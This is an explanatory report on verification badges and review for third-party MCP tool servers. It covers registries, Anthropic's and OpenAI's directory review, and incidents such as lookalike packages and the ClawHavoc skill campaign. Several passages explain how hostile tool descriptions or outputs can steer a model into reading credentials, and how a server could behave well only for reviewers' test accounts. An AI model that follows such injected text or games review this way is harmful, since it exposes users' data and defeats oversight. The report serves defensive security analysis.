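# Verification badges and review status for third-party AI tool servers: what they can certify and who would issue them

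## Tool servers, registries and the kinds of badge they carry

A verification badge on an AI tool server is a visible label by which an issuer, such as a registry, software company or security firm, vouches for something about the server. A language model only produces text, so the application around it has to call another program to delete a file, query a database or send an email. A common standard for those calls is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, and a tool server is any program that offers tools over it. Anyone can write and publish one. The person who installs it usually can't judge the code, and a bad server may get hold of their files, passwords or mail. Badges are meant to address this problem, but people disagree about what they can honestly certify and who should issue them. A badge may also have a review status behind it, which is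 the longer record of whether, how and when the issuer examined the server.

### What passes between client and server

Here, "client" means the AI application that connects to tool servers. (MCP's technical documents call the application the host and reserve "client" for the connector inside it, but the project's blog uses the terms more loosely.) The client first asks a server which tools it has, and the server replies with a tool definition for each one. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that governs this exchange, describes a definition as containing a name, a plain-language description, an input format and, optionally, annotations about behaviour. The specification's example is a tool named `get_weather`, with a one-line description and a single input, a city name or zip code.

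The client then combines the tool definitions from all its servers into one list and gives it to the model, as Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* shows in a few lines of code. If a user asks about the weather in New York, the model picks `get_weather` from the list and fills in the city. The client sends the call to the server and passes the answer back to the model, which writes the reply.

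The model chooses among tools by reading descriptions that the servers' own developers wrote. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) reports that four popular clients ran whichever tool the model named, without independently checking the choice or its inputs. A hostile description can therefore steer the model into reading a credentials file even if the server contains no malicious code. By default, these clients ask the user to confirm each call, but they also offer an automatic mode that skips this step.

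The annotations are hints, such as "this tool only reads", and they don't protect against a dishonest developer. A server can carry that hint and still delete the user's files, as Model Context Protocol (2026) acknowledged in a March post on its blog. The specification therefore requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, but clients then need a way to decide which servers to trust. According to the same post, most clients trust a server because it has been installed. Badges are an attempt to give them a better basis for that decision.

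What a badge can cover depends heavily on where the server runs. A local server is code that the user installs. The client launches it on the user's own machine with a command from the client's settings file, and it runs with that user's permissions. For a remote server, the settings file needs only a web address, and the code stays on the developer's computers. MCP's documentation gives a server for reading local files as an example of a local server, and the server that the error-tracking company Sentry runs on its own platform as an example of a remote one. Both types are common in the official MCP registry, where *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) found that 73.1% of all version records declared an installable package and 35.9% a remote address (some declared both).

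A package is a fixed file, so a reviewer can inspect it and publish its cryptographic fingerprint, and a user can check that their copy is the one the reviewer saw. Outsiders never see the code running on a remote server. They can read any source the developer publishes, or send test calls and examine the responses, but neither method shows that the server is still running the program they examined last week. A remote server can't read the user's disk by itself, but it receives whatever the client sends, which may still be a lot of data.

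### One entry's route, and where marks attach

A developer might write a weather server, keep the source on GitHub, and publish it as a package, `weather-mcp`, on npm, the public package registry for JavaScript. The developer then submits a short record to the official MCP registry, which is backed by Anthropic, GitHub, Microsoft and the directory PulseMCP. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* uses this same example to explain that the record contains no code. It maps "weather v1.2.0" to the npm package, under a name such as `io.github.username/weather`. The registry checks that the publisher controls that GitHub account but leaves code scanning to others. Marketplaces and other directories copy the record, perhaps once an hour, and add ratings or their own selection. Clients are supposed to read from those directories, where users see the listing, rather than from the official registry.

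A server can receive a mark at each of these stops. On npm, the mark can be a signed statement of how the developer built the package. The official registry can verify the name. A directory can check the company behind the entry, have a person test the server, or run a scanner over it. The client controls which of these marks it displays and whether it compares fingerprints before launching anything. GitHub adds stars and forks, which nobody issues as badges but users read as such.

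The marks don't necessarily stay with the entry, though. Kraishan found that none of the registry's version records contain the tool definitions, so a mark on such a record covers a name and a pointer but not the text that the model will read. A tool definition also has no field for a badge. A person may see the mark during installation, but the model that later picks the tool doesn't see it unless the client passes it on.

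Many servers have no package to which a signed build record could attach. *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts* (Schipper, 2026) reports on an index of 74,101 servers as it stood on 6 September 2026. Only 5,143 of them were on npm or its Python equivalent, PyPI. The rest are repositories that users copy and run.

The official registry held 21,643 servers in Kraishan's August 2026 snapshot. Schipper counted 2,539 new repositories containing an MCP server in February 2026 and 12,621 in August. Spending half an hour on each of August's new repositories would take about 6,300 hours, or roughly forty people working full time for a month, not counting updates to older servers. Perhaps unsurprisingly, the security firm OX, in The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), found no marketplace vetting across the 15,465 servers it had indexed, though OX is a vendor with an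 interest in that finding.

### The parts of a badge

Any badge has an issuer, a subject, a claim, some evidence, a date, and conditions under which the issuer would withdraw it. In the official registry's check on names, the issuer is the registry, the subject is the name `io.github.username/weather`, and the claim is that whoever published the entry controls that GitHub account. The evidence is a login through GitHub or, for a name built on a web domain, proof that the publisher controls the domain. The date is the day of publication. As for withdrawal, when the registry opened, Model Context Protocol (2025) invited users to flag spam, malicious code and impersonation, after which the maintainers can bar an entry and take it down. Full revocation would also have to reach people who have already installed the server, which taking down a listing doesn't do by itself.

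Users are most likely to misread a badge's subject, which can be a person or company, a name, one exact version of a package, or a running service. Someone who sees "verified" beside a server will probably assume it refers to the software, but the issuer may have checked only a company's registration papers.

Schipper sorts evidence into three grades. A signal is *attested* if a verifiable record backs it, such as a signed build; *reported* if a third party asserted it and someone else passed it on; and *inferred* if it rests on a keyword match, a pattern or a score. Of the 74,101 servers, 2,122 had a build attestation and 18,946 had a signal from the official registry. Schipper classes the registry signals as reported.

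### Five kinds of claim

Nearly all the badges that issuers now put on tool servers stand for one of five claims, or for several of them combined in a single tick.

- Control of a name (namespace verification): the issuer asserts that the publisher controls the account or internet domain in the server's name, and leaves out who the publisher is and what the code does.
- Legal identity (publisher verification): the issuer asserts that a particular company or person stands behind the entry, and leaves out whether their software is safe.
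- Origin of the build (provenance attestation): the issuer asserts that a package came from certain source code through a certain build process, and leaves out whether anyone has read that source.
- Human review: the issuer asserts that a person examined the server against some set of criteria and passed it, and leaves out whatever the criteria omit.
- Automated scan: the issuer asserts that a program looked for known warning signs on a given day and raised no serious alarm, and leaves out every flaw that has no known sign.

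A green scan result can also mislead, because the scanner may never have read the source. Schipper writes that every dashboard he had seen showed such cases in green, just like those where the scanner had read the source and found nothing. His own index labels servers whose source was not read "insufficient evidence" if they would otherwise get a good grade. In September, 1,944 servers had this label.

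### Four failures a badge might guard against

The simplest failure is impersonation. *Malicious code in mcp-server-postgres (npm)*, a June 2026 entry in the public vulnerability database OSV, describes an npm package that took the unprefixed name `mcp-server-postgres`. The name was available because the official Postgres server's name includes an organisation's prefix. When installed, the package sent details of the user's machine to an outside address.

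A more elaborate case involved a server for the Oura Ring, a health tracker. *SmartLoader Clones Oura Ring MCP to Deploy Supply Chain Attack* (2026), from the security firm Straiker, describes how attackers copied the genuine server, set up at least five fake GitHub accounts to supply forks and contributors, and got their version into public registries including MCP Market. The visible source matched the original, and the malware was in one extra file in the download. A check on the name would have correctly passed without exposing the fake, because the attackers did control the account they published from. The user would have had to know that the real server belonged to somebody else.

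A server can also be hostile from the start without copying anyone's product. *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (The Hacker News, December 2026) covered the firm Apiiro's analysis of two servers that posed as helpers for traders on the crypto exchanges Lighter and Aster. In Apiiro's test, the malware started before the agent's first tool call, so approving or refusing each call would not have protected the user. Popularity was no guide either, because 1,222 of the 1,319 accounts that had starred, forked or posted on the operation's repositories looked like products of an account farm. Users copied the servers straight from GitHub, so no package registry scanned them.

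An honest publisher's server can still have a security hole. Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, a French government directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang would all pass an identity check, but Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* that they all had to fix the same type of flaw in their MCP servers. Each server would fetch an address that the agent supplied without checking where it led, so anyone able to steer the agent could point the server at internal systems.

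Security holes may well be the most common of the four. Kraishan's scanner covered 14,353 servers and found that about 7.6% had a serious weakness, after a correction for false alarms. It found no overt instructions hidden in tool descriptions, though it could have missed disguised ones.

Last, a sound server may change after someone has vouched for it. The email company Postmark reported that an npm package, `postmark-mcp`, used its name without permission. The package's author built trust over fifteen versions, then added code in version 1.0.16 that secretly copied users' emails to an outside server. A reviewer who checked only how the earlier versions behaved would probably have approved them. Changes needn't be malicious or come with a new version number. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that 7 of 59 real tools changed their responses over eleven weeks while their versions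 stayed the same.

| Claim | Impersonation | Hostile from the start | Honest server with a hole | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control of a name | Yes, if the user knows the right name | No | No | No |
| Legal identity | Yes | Deters, since someone is answerable | No | Deters |
| Origin of the build | Partly: points to the source | No, though it helps inspectors | No | Exposes a swapped package, not a bad new release |
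| Human review | Yes, if reviewers check authorship | Partly | Partly | Only if reviewers look again |
| Automated scan | Little | Partly: known patterns | Partly: known patterns | Only if the issuer scans again |

### Who should issue the marks

People who work on this hold roughly five positions. The maintainers of the official registry want an open catalogue that verifies who owns each name, with vetting left to others. Some people want the companies that run the assistants to do the vetting, since they can review a server before listing it in their own directories. Some engineers want a trusted builder to produce each server from one fixed copy of its source and sign the result, so that the badge applies to one exact file. Others prefer independent certifiers or public authorities, who would test servers against a published standard and have no catalogue of their own to fill. And some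 object to any single badge. They would show users and clients the separate facts, each with its date and evidence, and rely on limits around the server for protection.

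## The open registry: prove who owns the name, leave vetting to others

The maintainers of the official MCP registry opened it in September 2025 and still call it a preview. They check names and little else. At the end of November 2026, they warned in the registry's documentation that they might reset the data. Model Context Protocol's April 2026 charter for the working group that runs the registry gives no target date for a finished version.

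### The case for doing so little

Checking names takes little work because software can do all of it. The publisher logs in, the registry compares the login with the requested name, and nobody has to read any code. The charter lists four current members and one half-hour meeting a week, while developers created more than 12,000 server repositories in August. If a group that small promised to review servers, it would either build up a huge backlog or approve servers without reading their code.

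The registry also avoids making anyone a gatekeeper. A developer with a GitHub account or a domain can publish an open- or closed-source server without a competitor's approval. The group's charter puts ranking servers out of scope. One of the group's two leads works for PulseMCP, which runs its own directory, and former members came from Anthropic and GitHub, so if the group ranked servers, its members would often be judging their employers' rivals.

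Users also want different things, since a hobbyist may be happy to try anything while a bank may want only ten approved servers. At launch, the Model Context Protocol project left each client's marketplace to serve its own users, and expected companies with strict security rules to run private registries fed by the same data. GitHub keeps its own selection of servers. Its *How to find, install, and manage MCP servers* tells developers to publish to the official registry first, then email GitHub to ask for inclusion.

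Perhaps the best argument for proving who owns a name is that every other badge depends on it. If five people can publish a server called "weather", readers can't tell which one a reviewer approved or which one a warning is about. Reviewers, scanners and certifiers can share one list of names, each with a known holder, even if they disagree about everything else.

Model Context Protocol relies on both package registries and marketplaces for security scanning. A server with only a remote address has no package, so only a marketplace could scan it, and OX found no vetting at the five marketplaces it studied. A remote server may therefore reach a user without anyone having examined it.

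### How a publisher proves a name

Every name in the registry starts with a prefix that depends on how the publisher logs in. According to the Model Context Protocol's authentication guide, an individual developer runs a publishing program, which prints a web link and a code. They open the link, log in to GitHub and enter the code. The registry then lets them publish under `io.github.username/`, where `username` is their GitHub username.

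For a GitHub organisation, only an owner can publish under its name. Ordinary membership used to be enough, so any member could have overwritten the organisation's entries. The interactive login currently can't see anyone's role in an organisation, which leaves owners with two routes. They can supply an access token that lets the registry read their role, or they can publish from GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running automated jobs. A job there carries a signed identity from GitHub, and the registry accepts it in place of a login. (This identity shows whose job published the entry. It doesn't show how anyone built the package.)

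A company that wants the prefix `com.example/` has to prove that it controls example.com. It generates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps the private key, and puts the public one in a text record in the domain's DNS settings. At login, the publishing program signs a timestamp with the private key, and the registry checks the signature against the public key. The company can instead put the record in a file at a fixed address on its website, and the registry fetches it from there. According to the registry's README, as reproduced on pkg.go.dev, the DNS record is proof for a domain and its subdomains, but the file is proof only for the domain itself.

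### Tying the program to the name

A login shows who wrote an entry, but that person may have nothing to do with the program the entry points to. For most packages, the registry therefore requires a marker inside the package that repeats the server's registered name. Zscaler's *Official MCP Registry*, for instance, shows that the security company's README has a hidden comment with the text `mcp-name: io.github.zscaler/zscaler-mcp-server`. Normally only someone who can publish the package can add that line, so a match means that the entry and the package have the same owner, or at least that the package's owner agreed to the link.

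The rules vary with the type of package, and Model Context Protocol's *Package Types* gives them in detail:

| Where the program is | What ties it to the entry |
|---|---|
| npm | A field in the package's settings file |
| PyPI (Python) and NuGet (.NET) | A line in the README, which may be a hidden comment |
| Cargo (Rust) | The same line, but in visible text |
| Docker and similar images | A label on the image |
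| MCPB bundle | No ownership marker; the download address must contain "mcp", and the entry must state the file's fingerprint |
| Remote server | Nothing |

An MCPB bundle is a ready-built program that a developer hosts on a GitHub or GitLab release page. The registry doesn't check the file's fingerprint in the entry, but clients do before they install the file. The clients' check protects users if somebody swaps the file later, but it doesn't show that the entry's publisher made the file. Under these rules, a publisher could apparently list somebody else's bundle.

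The registry used to require a remote server's web address to match its name. A contributor, joelverhagen (2025), proposed dropping this rule in *Remove namespace match validation for websiteUrl and remote URL* on 14 November 2025, and a maintainer merged the change three days later. The old rule was presumably awkward for developers who had a GitHub name and hosted their server on another company's platform. Now a server called `com.example/weather` can point to any public address, and several publishers can list the same address under different names. Model Context Protocol warns users of the data not to infer ownership or endorsement from a shared address. Someone who sees a company's domain in a server's name will probably still assume their data goes to that company. This affects a good part of the registry, since more than a third of its version records declare a remote address.

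### What the maintainers remove and what they keep

Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* lists four grounds for removal: illegal content, malware, spam and servers that don't work. The malware rule applies regardless of intent, so a researcher can't publish malware even to demonstrate an attack. Spam includes submitting the same server many times under different names.

The policy also lists servers the maintainers won't remove: those that are low-quality or buggy, duplicate other servers, contain adult content, or have security vulnerabilities. Removing vulnerable servers would take a lot of work. Going by Kraishan's estimate of serious weaknesses, the maintainers would have about 1,100 cases to confirm and argue over, with new ones arriving every day. Under this policy, though, a server with a known vulnerability can keep its place and its verified name even if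 its developer never fixes the problem.

It is unclear whether the registry would remove a server for impersonation. Users can flag it, and the terms of service forbid developers from falsely implying that a third party is behind their server (Model Context Protocol, 2025), but the policy doesn't list impersonation among the things it removes. A maintainer could presumably act under the terms, or treat a harmful fake as malware, though a harmless lookalike might well stay up.

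Model Context Protocol advises users who find a malicious server to report it to the package registry that hosts the code, then open an issue on the MCP registry's GitHub page. The maintainers remove a server by setting its status to "deleted". The entry's data normally stays available to anyone who queries the registry, and the maintainers overwrite or erase it only in extreme cases, such as when the data itself is unlawful. Marketplaces may drop a deleted server from their own listings, but they are not obliged to. A marketplace that copies new entries but ignores status changes would go on showing the server as normal.

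A developer who disagrees with a removal can appeal by opening a GitHub issue that names the server and explains why it doesn't meet the criteria for removal. The policy doesn't set a deadline for an answer or provide for a separate body to hear the appeal.

The maintainers advise users of the registry's data to "assume minimal-to-no moderation", and the terms offer the registry "as is", with no guarantee that any server is safe. Under the terms, a company can write that its data comes from the Official MCP Registry, but not that it has "partnered" with the registry. The maintainers evidently expected some people to treat a listing as an endorsement.

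### A verified name can still be the wrong name

Control of a name proves that the publisher holds a certain account or domain, but the user still has to know which account or domain is the right one. Zscaler's prefix, `io.github.zscaler/`, is based on a GitHub username, so a cautious user would have to check that the account belongs to the company. A prefix based on the company's own domain would be easier to recognise, but the registry lets publishers use either.

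Lookalike names are easy to find. Li and Gao grouped the MCP packages on npm whose names were the same apart from additions such as `-mcp`, `-mcp-server` or a leading `mcp-`. They found 408 groups, and in 80.6% of them the packages had different maintainers. Many of these will be innocent, since two developers can each write a server for the same service and pick the obvious name. But a user can't distinguish those cases from a deliberate copy by name alone. The official registry's prefixes help if the client displays the whole name and the user reads it.

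A prefix is also useless if the registry doesn't enforce it, as ClawHub found in June 2026. ClawHub is the public registry for OpenClaw, an open-source personal AI agent, and it carries skills and plugins rather than tool servers. *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Manifold Security found 23 plugins under the prefixes `@openclaw` and `@clawhub` that belonged to unrelated accounts, including `@openclaw/security-gate`. ClawHub's documentation required the prefix to match the publisher, but the registry hadn't applied the rule consistently. According to Help Net Security's *23 ClawHub plugins squatting official scopes expose AI registry security gaps*, it hadn't restricted the official prefixes to their owners for every package already published.

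Manifold read the code of all 23 plugins and found nothing malicious, so nobody is known to have used this weakness for an attack. According to VPNCentral's *23 ClawHub Plugins Used Official-Looking Scopes to Impersonate Trusted OpenClaw Tools*, ClawHub had removed the plugins from public view by 19 June, two days after Manifold's report on 17 June.

The official MCP registry's login would have blocked these plugins, because only an owner of the `openclaw` organisation on GitHub can publish under `io.github.openclaw/`. The login wouldn't stop someone from opening a GitHub account with a similar name and publishing under that name.

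ClawHub also added a procedure for disputes over names, described in OpenClaw's *Org and Namespace Claims*. A claimant submits public evidence, such as a project's GitHub history, control of a matching domain or a trademark. Staff can reserve the name, transfer it, rename or hide the existing listing, ask for more proof, or refuse. They also consider who already uses the name and how a change would affect users, so a claimant with a matching trademark may still lose.

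Even a registry that only manages names may have to decide who deserves one. The official MCP registry largely avoids this by borrowing its names from GitHub and the domain name system, which have their own ways of settling disputes. npm avoids it by giving each prefix to whoever registers it first, without checking trademarks, as SafeDep's *npm Scope Squatting* notes.

### Names that change hands

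The registry checks control when someone publishes, but accounts and domains can pass to new owners afterwards. Li and Gao measured how often attackers could exploit this. In June and July 2025, before the official registry opened, they collected 67,057 servers from six other sources: npm, the registry Smithery, and four directories that mostly link to code on GitHub. In the four directories, they found 1,379 dead links. GitHub releases the username of a deleted account after 90 days, and for 212 of the dead links the username was available. An attacker could register it and recreate the missing repository, and the old listing would then link to the attacker's code.

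Renamed accounts carry a similar risk. GitHub redirects visitors from the old username to the new one, but the redirect ends once someone else registers the old name and recreates the repository. Li and Gao found 304 accounts that could be hijacked this way. They didn't take over any of them, so their figures measure opportunities for attack rather than actual attacks.

An attacker may not need to wait for a name to lapse. The directory mcp.so let developers post sample settings for their servers, and some developers pasted in their own GitHub access tokens. Among 5,659 samples, Li and Gao found nine tokens, five of which still worked. An attacker could use a working token to gain write access to the developer's public repositories and change a trusted server under its real name. When Li and Gao checked again after reporting the problem, only one token remained, and it had expired.

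Domains lapse too. OX tried to look up the 5,095 distinct hostnames used by the servers in its October 2026 study. It reported through The Hacker News that 2.3% of them, about 117, no longer resolved. Six were on expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year. A buyer would receive the requests of every agent still set up to call the old server, including any data in them.

Six of 5,095 hostnames is a very small share, and Li and Gao's 516 accounts are also a small part of their sample. But the attack is cheap, and the official registry's checks don't seem designed to catch it. Someone who buys an expired domain can add their own DNS record and pass the test. Under the authentication guide, a GitHub name likewise goes to whoever holds the username now, with no mention of whether the same person held it last year. In either case, the registry would correctly verify that the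 new holder controls the name, but a long-standing user would think it still belonged to the previous one.

A registry could reduce this risk without reading any code. GitHub gives each account a permanent number, which doesn't pass to the next person who takes the username. A registry that stored this number could detect when a username has a new owner and warn users before they accept the next version. Domains are harder, because a new key may mean a new owner or just routine maintenance.

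### Would verified identity have stopped ClawHavoc?

ClawHub had a much more serious problem in early 2026, when attackers filled it with malicious agent skills. The skills posed as wallet trackers, YouTube tools and automatic updaters. Their documentation looked professional and had a "Prerequisites" section with instructions to install a helper program first. On Windows, the program came in a password-protected archive to keep antivirus scanners from inspecting it. On a Mac, the instructions were to paste a command into the terminal that installed Atomic Stealer, which steals passwords, browser data and crypto wallets. The security firm Koi (2026) exposed the campaign on 1 February and named it ClawHavoc.

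Counts of malicious skills differ a lot. Antiy's *ClawHavoc* gives the highest count, at least 1,184 packages from twelve accounts by 5 February. Koi first found 341 among the 2,857 skills it audited, 335 of them from this campaign. On 16 February, when ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills, Koi raised its total to 824. An academic audit, *ClawdPwned*, judged only 49 of 2,556 skills likely to be malicious.

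The figures differ partly because the groups counted different things. Antiy included every skill that had ever appeared on ClawHub, even those staff had already removed, while Koi audited the skills available at the time. The academic audit used a general list of security risks for AI applications and may have covered the market at a different time. Antiy's figure is the best guide to how much the attackers uploaded, and Koi's is the best guide to what a user browsing the site might have found.

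ClawHub had a limited identity requirement, which was that publishers needed a GitHub account at least a week old. The official MCP registry also accepts a GitHub login, and its guide mentions no minimum account age, so all twelve accounts would probably have qualified there too.

Prefixed names would have helped against one part of the campaign. Koi found more than two dozen skills that imitated the name of ClawHub's command-line tool, including `clawhubb` and `cllawhub`. Under the MCP registry's rules, the second would have appeared as something like `io.github.hightower6eu/cllawhub`, and some users would have noticed that the publisher wasn't ClawHub. But someone installing a `solana-wallet-tracker` usually has no particular publisher in mind, so no prefix would look wrong to them.

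Checking publishers' legal identities would have raised the attackers' costs, though maybe not by much. Twelve accounts published 1,184 packages, so each identity would have covered about a hundred packages. If the attackers paid the going rate for Atomic Stealer, which Koi puts at $500 to $1,000 a month, they were also willing to spend money. And PolySwarm suggests that some of the twelve accounts may originally have belonged to other people, in which case the attackers would have taken over accounts whose honest owners had already passed the identity check.

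The comparison with OpenClaw may be unfair to the MCP registry, because OpenClaw's users installed skills straight from an open catalogue, which MCP's maintainers tell clients not to do. A marketplace in between could have refused to list the bad skills, but only if it had checked them.

A limit on uploads might have hindered the attackers more than an identity check. Two accounts supplied 1,067 of Antiy's 1,184 packages, and one of them, `hightower6eu`, published 354 on 31 January alone. If ClawHub had allowed each new account ten uploads a day, the attackers would have needed 36 accounts to publish that many in a day. The volume also made their skills more visible. OpenSourceMalware put this user's downloads at almost 7,000, enough to place some of the skills among the most downloaded on the site. A cap suits an open registry because nobody has to judge any code, and the MCP registry's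 maintainers are considering stricter rate limits.

Verified accounts should at least make clean-up easier, because staff who find one malicious skill can remove everything else from the same publisher. ClawHub didn't do this at first. After the mass removal, Antiy found 60 malicious packages still available, all from one account, with a combined 14,285 downloads. ClawHub then let users report skills and hid any that three different people had reported. Antiy called such measures necessary but far from sufficient. Meanwhile, according to PolySwarm, the attackers began putting their instructions in comments on the site, which checking a skill's publisher does not prevent.

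## Review by the companies that run the assistants

The official registry's maintainers leave vetting to intermediaries between the registry and the user, which for many people means the company that runs their AI assistant. Anthropic, OpenAI, GitHub and Microsoft each run a directory of tool servers for their own products, and each can refuse a server that the official registry would accept.

### What the client's maker can see and do

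The company that makes the client often handles a server's traffic, while a registry stores only a record of the server. When someone adds a remote server through Claude's settings, all requests to it come from Anthropic's cloud machines, even if the person is using a phone. In April 2026, Anthropic told developers that its telemetry includes everything passed into a tool call and everything the server sends back. *Observability for developers building connectors* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a dashboard that has given developers some of this data since June, such as error rates and response times. An outside reviewer sees only the responses to their own test calls. Anthropic could notice that a weather tool had begun to return pages of instructions, if it checks for such changes.

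Anthropic can't see calls from other companies' clients, though, or calls to local servers on a user's machine. It might not notice if a server treated Claude's users well but other users badly.

The client's maker can also act on what it finds. Unlike the official registry's maintainers, it controls which tool definitions reach the model, when the client asks the user for permission, and whether a call goes out.

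Review is especially useful when the company that runs the assistant also controls its permissions. Anthropic lets Claude use hints such as "this tool only reads" to decide when to ask for confirmation. Depending on the user's settings, Claude may run a tool marked read-only without asking each time. A false hint could remove that safeguard, so a company that acts on the hints has a good reason to check them.

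A company that runs an assistant also has a reputation to protect. If a bad server leaks someone's mail through Claude or ChatGPT, that person will probably blame the assistant, no matter who wrote the server. Under Anthropic's directory terms, developers agree to cover claims against Anthropic that arise from their software, and Anthropic takes on no obligation to monitor it. So the pressure to review well comes mostly from customers who might leave.

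### Anthropic's three labels

Anthropic calls tool servers "connectors" and marks each one with one of three labels, which Anthropic defined as follows in November 2026:

- *Verified* connectors have a checkmark. Anthropic has tested their tools and found that they met its directory rules at the time.
- *Community* connectors have passed a screening but not an in-depth review. Claude reminds users of this before they connect.
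- *Custom* connectors are ones that users add themselves by web address. Anthropic hasn't reviewed them.

Anyone on a paid Claude plan can submit a remote server. Software scans the submission for policy violations, and by default Anthropic then lists the server as Community. Anthropic may later select listings "flagged as highly useful to Claude users" for Verified review, in which a person runs a functional test of each tool. An automatic process chooses the candidates, so developers can't apply.

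Human review therefore goes to the connectors that seem most useful, which may not be the riskiest. This is partly reasonable, because a popular connector can harm more people. But a hostile server from an unknown developer may never become popular enough for a person to review it, and it can still steal from the few users it has.

The functional test mostly shows whether a tool works. Every tool must answer successfully when the reviewer gives it valid inputs, and a bare "Internal Server Error" fails. This should catch broken and careless servers. It is much weaker against a dishonest developer, because the developer supplies the reviewer's test account. A hostile server could recognise that account and behave perfectly whenever it logs in. Nor can the reviewer simply inspect the program instead, since the directory takes only remote servers as connectors, and those run on the developer's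 computers. (Developers can still distribute a local server inside a plugin, which is a package of files that may also contain skills.)

Anthropic has more specific rules for tool definitions. It rejects any tool that can both read and change data, such as an `api_request` tool that accepts every kind of request. A read-only hint applies to the whole tool, so no single hint would be accurate for a tool that does both. To defend against hostile descriptions, Anthropic also rejects those that contain hidden text, interfere with other tools, or tell Claude to fetch instructions from elsewhere or call software the user didn't ask for.

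Other rules concern what a server may do. Anthropic's Software Directory Policy bans software that extracts data from Claude's memory or chat history, and software that transfers money, serves advertisements or mainly generates images, video or audio with AI. Developers must control any service their software connects to, although the review criteria let them legitimately pass requests to someone else's service. This rule, if enforced, would keep out impostors like `postmark-mcp`.

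Enforcement may be the weak point. Anthropic asks developers on the submission form whether the service is their own, but doesn't ask for the proof of domain ownership that the official registry requires for domain-based names. All of the directory's rules apply to both Community and Verified connectors, but Anthropic may have only a scan and the developer's answers to judge whether a Community connector follows them.

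### From "quality and security" to "isn't a security audit"

Anthropic has changed its explanation of what the checkmark means. In late June 2026, its *Connector verification* defined a Verified connector as one the company had reviewed "for quality and security". In July, its *Connectors directory* listed "security, reliability, and compatibility". By 22 November, Anthropic wrote that it had tested a Verified connector's tools "for quality and compatibility", and that verification "isn't a security audit or a guarantee of how the connector will perform".

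The directory policy still lists safety and security among the aims of review, and the rules against hidden instructions are security rules. But in June Anthropic said the checkmark meant it had reviewed the connector for security, and it no longer says that. The November wording better reflects what a functional test can establish. A reader should take the checkmark to mean that a person tried each tool and it worked, and that Anthropic found no breach of its rules at the time.

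Anthropic also changed its submission process. In July, according to its *Submitting to the Connectors Directory*, only organisations on Team or Enterprise plans could submit a remote server, and they had to include access for a reviewer. By November, Anthropic accepted submissions from any paid plan, and reviewers asked for access only if the connector went on to Verified review. Many more developers can now get into the directory, and by default a person looks at fewer of their submissions before Anthropic lists them.

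Both the June and the November versions warn that a developer can change a connector's tools at any time. Anthropic tells developers to make such changes by updating their own server, with no need to resubmit. Edits to a listing, such as a new icon, do need a reviewer's approval. Anthropic says it conducts ongoing reviews, but a developer could still get the checkmark with harmless tools and add a harmful one the next day.

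Anthropic gives plugins more protection than remote servers. Each time a developer changes a plugin's files, Anthropic repeats the security scan from the first submission, and its directory keeps serving the last published version until the new one passes. Anthropic can do this because it can copy a plugin's files, which it can't do with the program behind a remote server. It could at least hold back new tool definitions from remote servers, as OpenAI does.

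### OpenAI approves the definitions

OpenAI lists tool servers as parts of plugins, in a directory that ChatGPT shares with the coding agent Codex. Under OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements*, every publisher must first verify an identity, as an individual or a business, and OpenAI rejects plugins published under any other name. The publisher must also prove control of the server's domain. According to OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*, the publisher does this by putting a token from OpenAI at a fixed address on the domain, where OpenAI can read it. The identity check would have hindered the people who cloned the Oura Ring server, because the directory would have shown the name they had verified instead of Oura's.

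The publisher then prepares a test account, a video, five requests that the plugin should handle and three that it should not. OpenAI's example is a plugin for searching notes, which should find the user's notes about a launch but should not transfer $100 to another account. OpenAI says it "may perform automated scans or manual reviews", so approval doesn't necessarily mean a person tried every request. The test account has the same weakness as Anthropic's.

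OpenAI's most distinctive measure is keeping its own copy of the tool definitions. When the publisher selects "Scan Tools", OpenAI fetches the names, descriptions, input formats and annotations from the server and stores them. Reviewers judge this snapshot, which becomes the published version.

OpenAI used to lock these definitions after publication, so any change to them needed a new review. Developers complained about this in the OpenAI forum thread *Widget uri versioning and app resubmission*. One pointed out that they would have to keep two versions of a server's interface running, one approved and one awaiting review. Another had republished an app and found it broken and unapproved.

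OpenAI now runs what it calls continuous review. It scans each published server daily and compares the tools with the approved definitions:

| What the developer did | What users get |
|---|---|
| Deleted a tool | The tool disappears as soon as a scan notices |
| Added a tool | Nothing new until the tool passes automated checks |
| Changed a tool's definition | The old definition until the new one passes |

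OpenAI gives the example of a developer who deletes a tool called `archive_note`, adds one called `create_note`, and changes `search` so that it accepts a folder. Users lose `archive_note` at the next scan. They may then gain `create_note` while the checks hold back the change to `search`. In that case, users keep the old version of `search`, without the folder option, and the developer's server must accept old-style searches in the meantime. A check that doesn't finish never counts as a pass, even if it has found nothing wrong. Developers can appeal a finding to the review team, but automatic updates pause during the appeal.

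OpenAI treats a change of address more strictly. Under its review requirements, a publisher who moves a server to a different host must submit a new plugin, while a change to the last part of the address needs only a new version. (The submission guide instead tells publishers to contact support about any change of address.) This is probably because only the address connects the approved definitions to the program that answers the calls. If publishers could change it freely, they could win approval for one server and then send users to another, perhaps on a domain that belongs to somebody else, which the official registry allows.

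The developer can still replace the program at any time without changing the server's address. OpenAI acknowledges that it "retains the definition, not a copy of your server implementation". Calls go to the live server, so a change there takes effect before any scan can find it.

If `postmark-mcp` had been a remote server in this directory, its author could have started copying users' emails without changing the tool's description, and the daily comparison would have found no change to hold back. Developers can also change what their tools return without a new review. The model reads that output, so a server with harmless definitions could still put hostile instructions in a search result.

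Holding the definitions is still worthwhile because it keeps a rewritten description or an unexpected new tool from reaching the model before OpenAI has checked it, and Anthropic describes no equivalent for connectors. But OpenAI's approval is evidence about a tool's description, and only weak evidence of how the tool will behave later.

### Curation at GitHub and Microsoft

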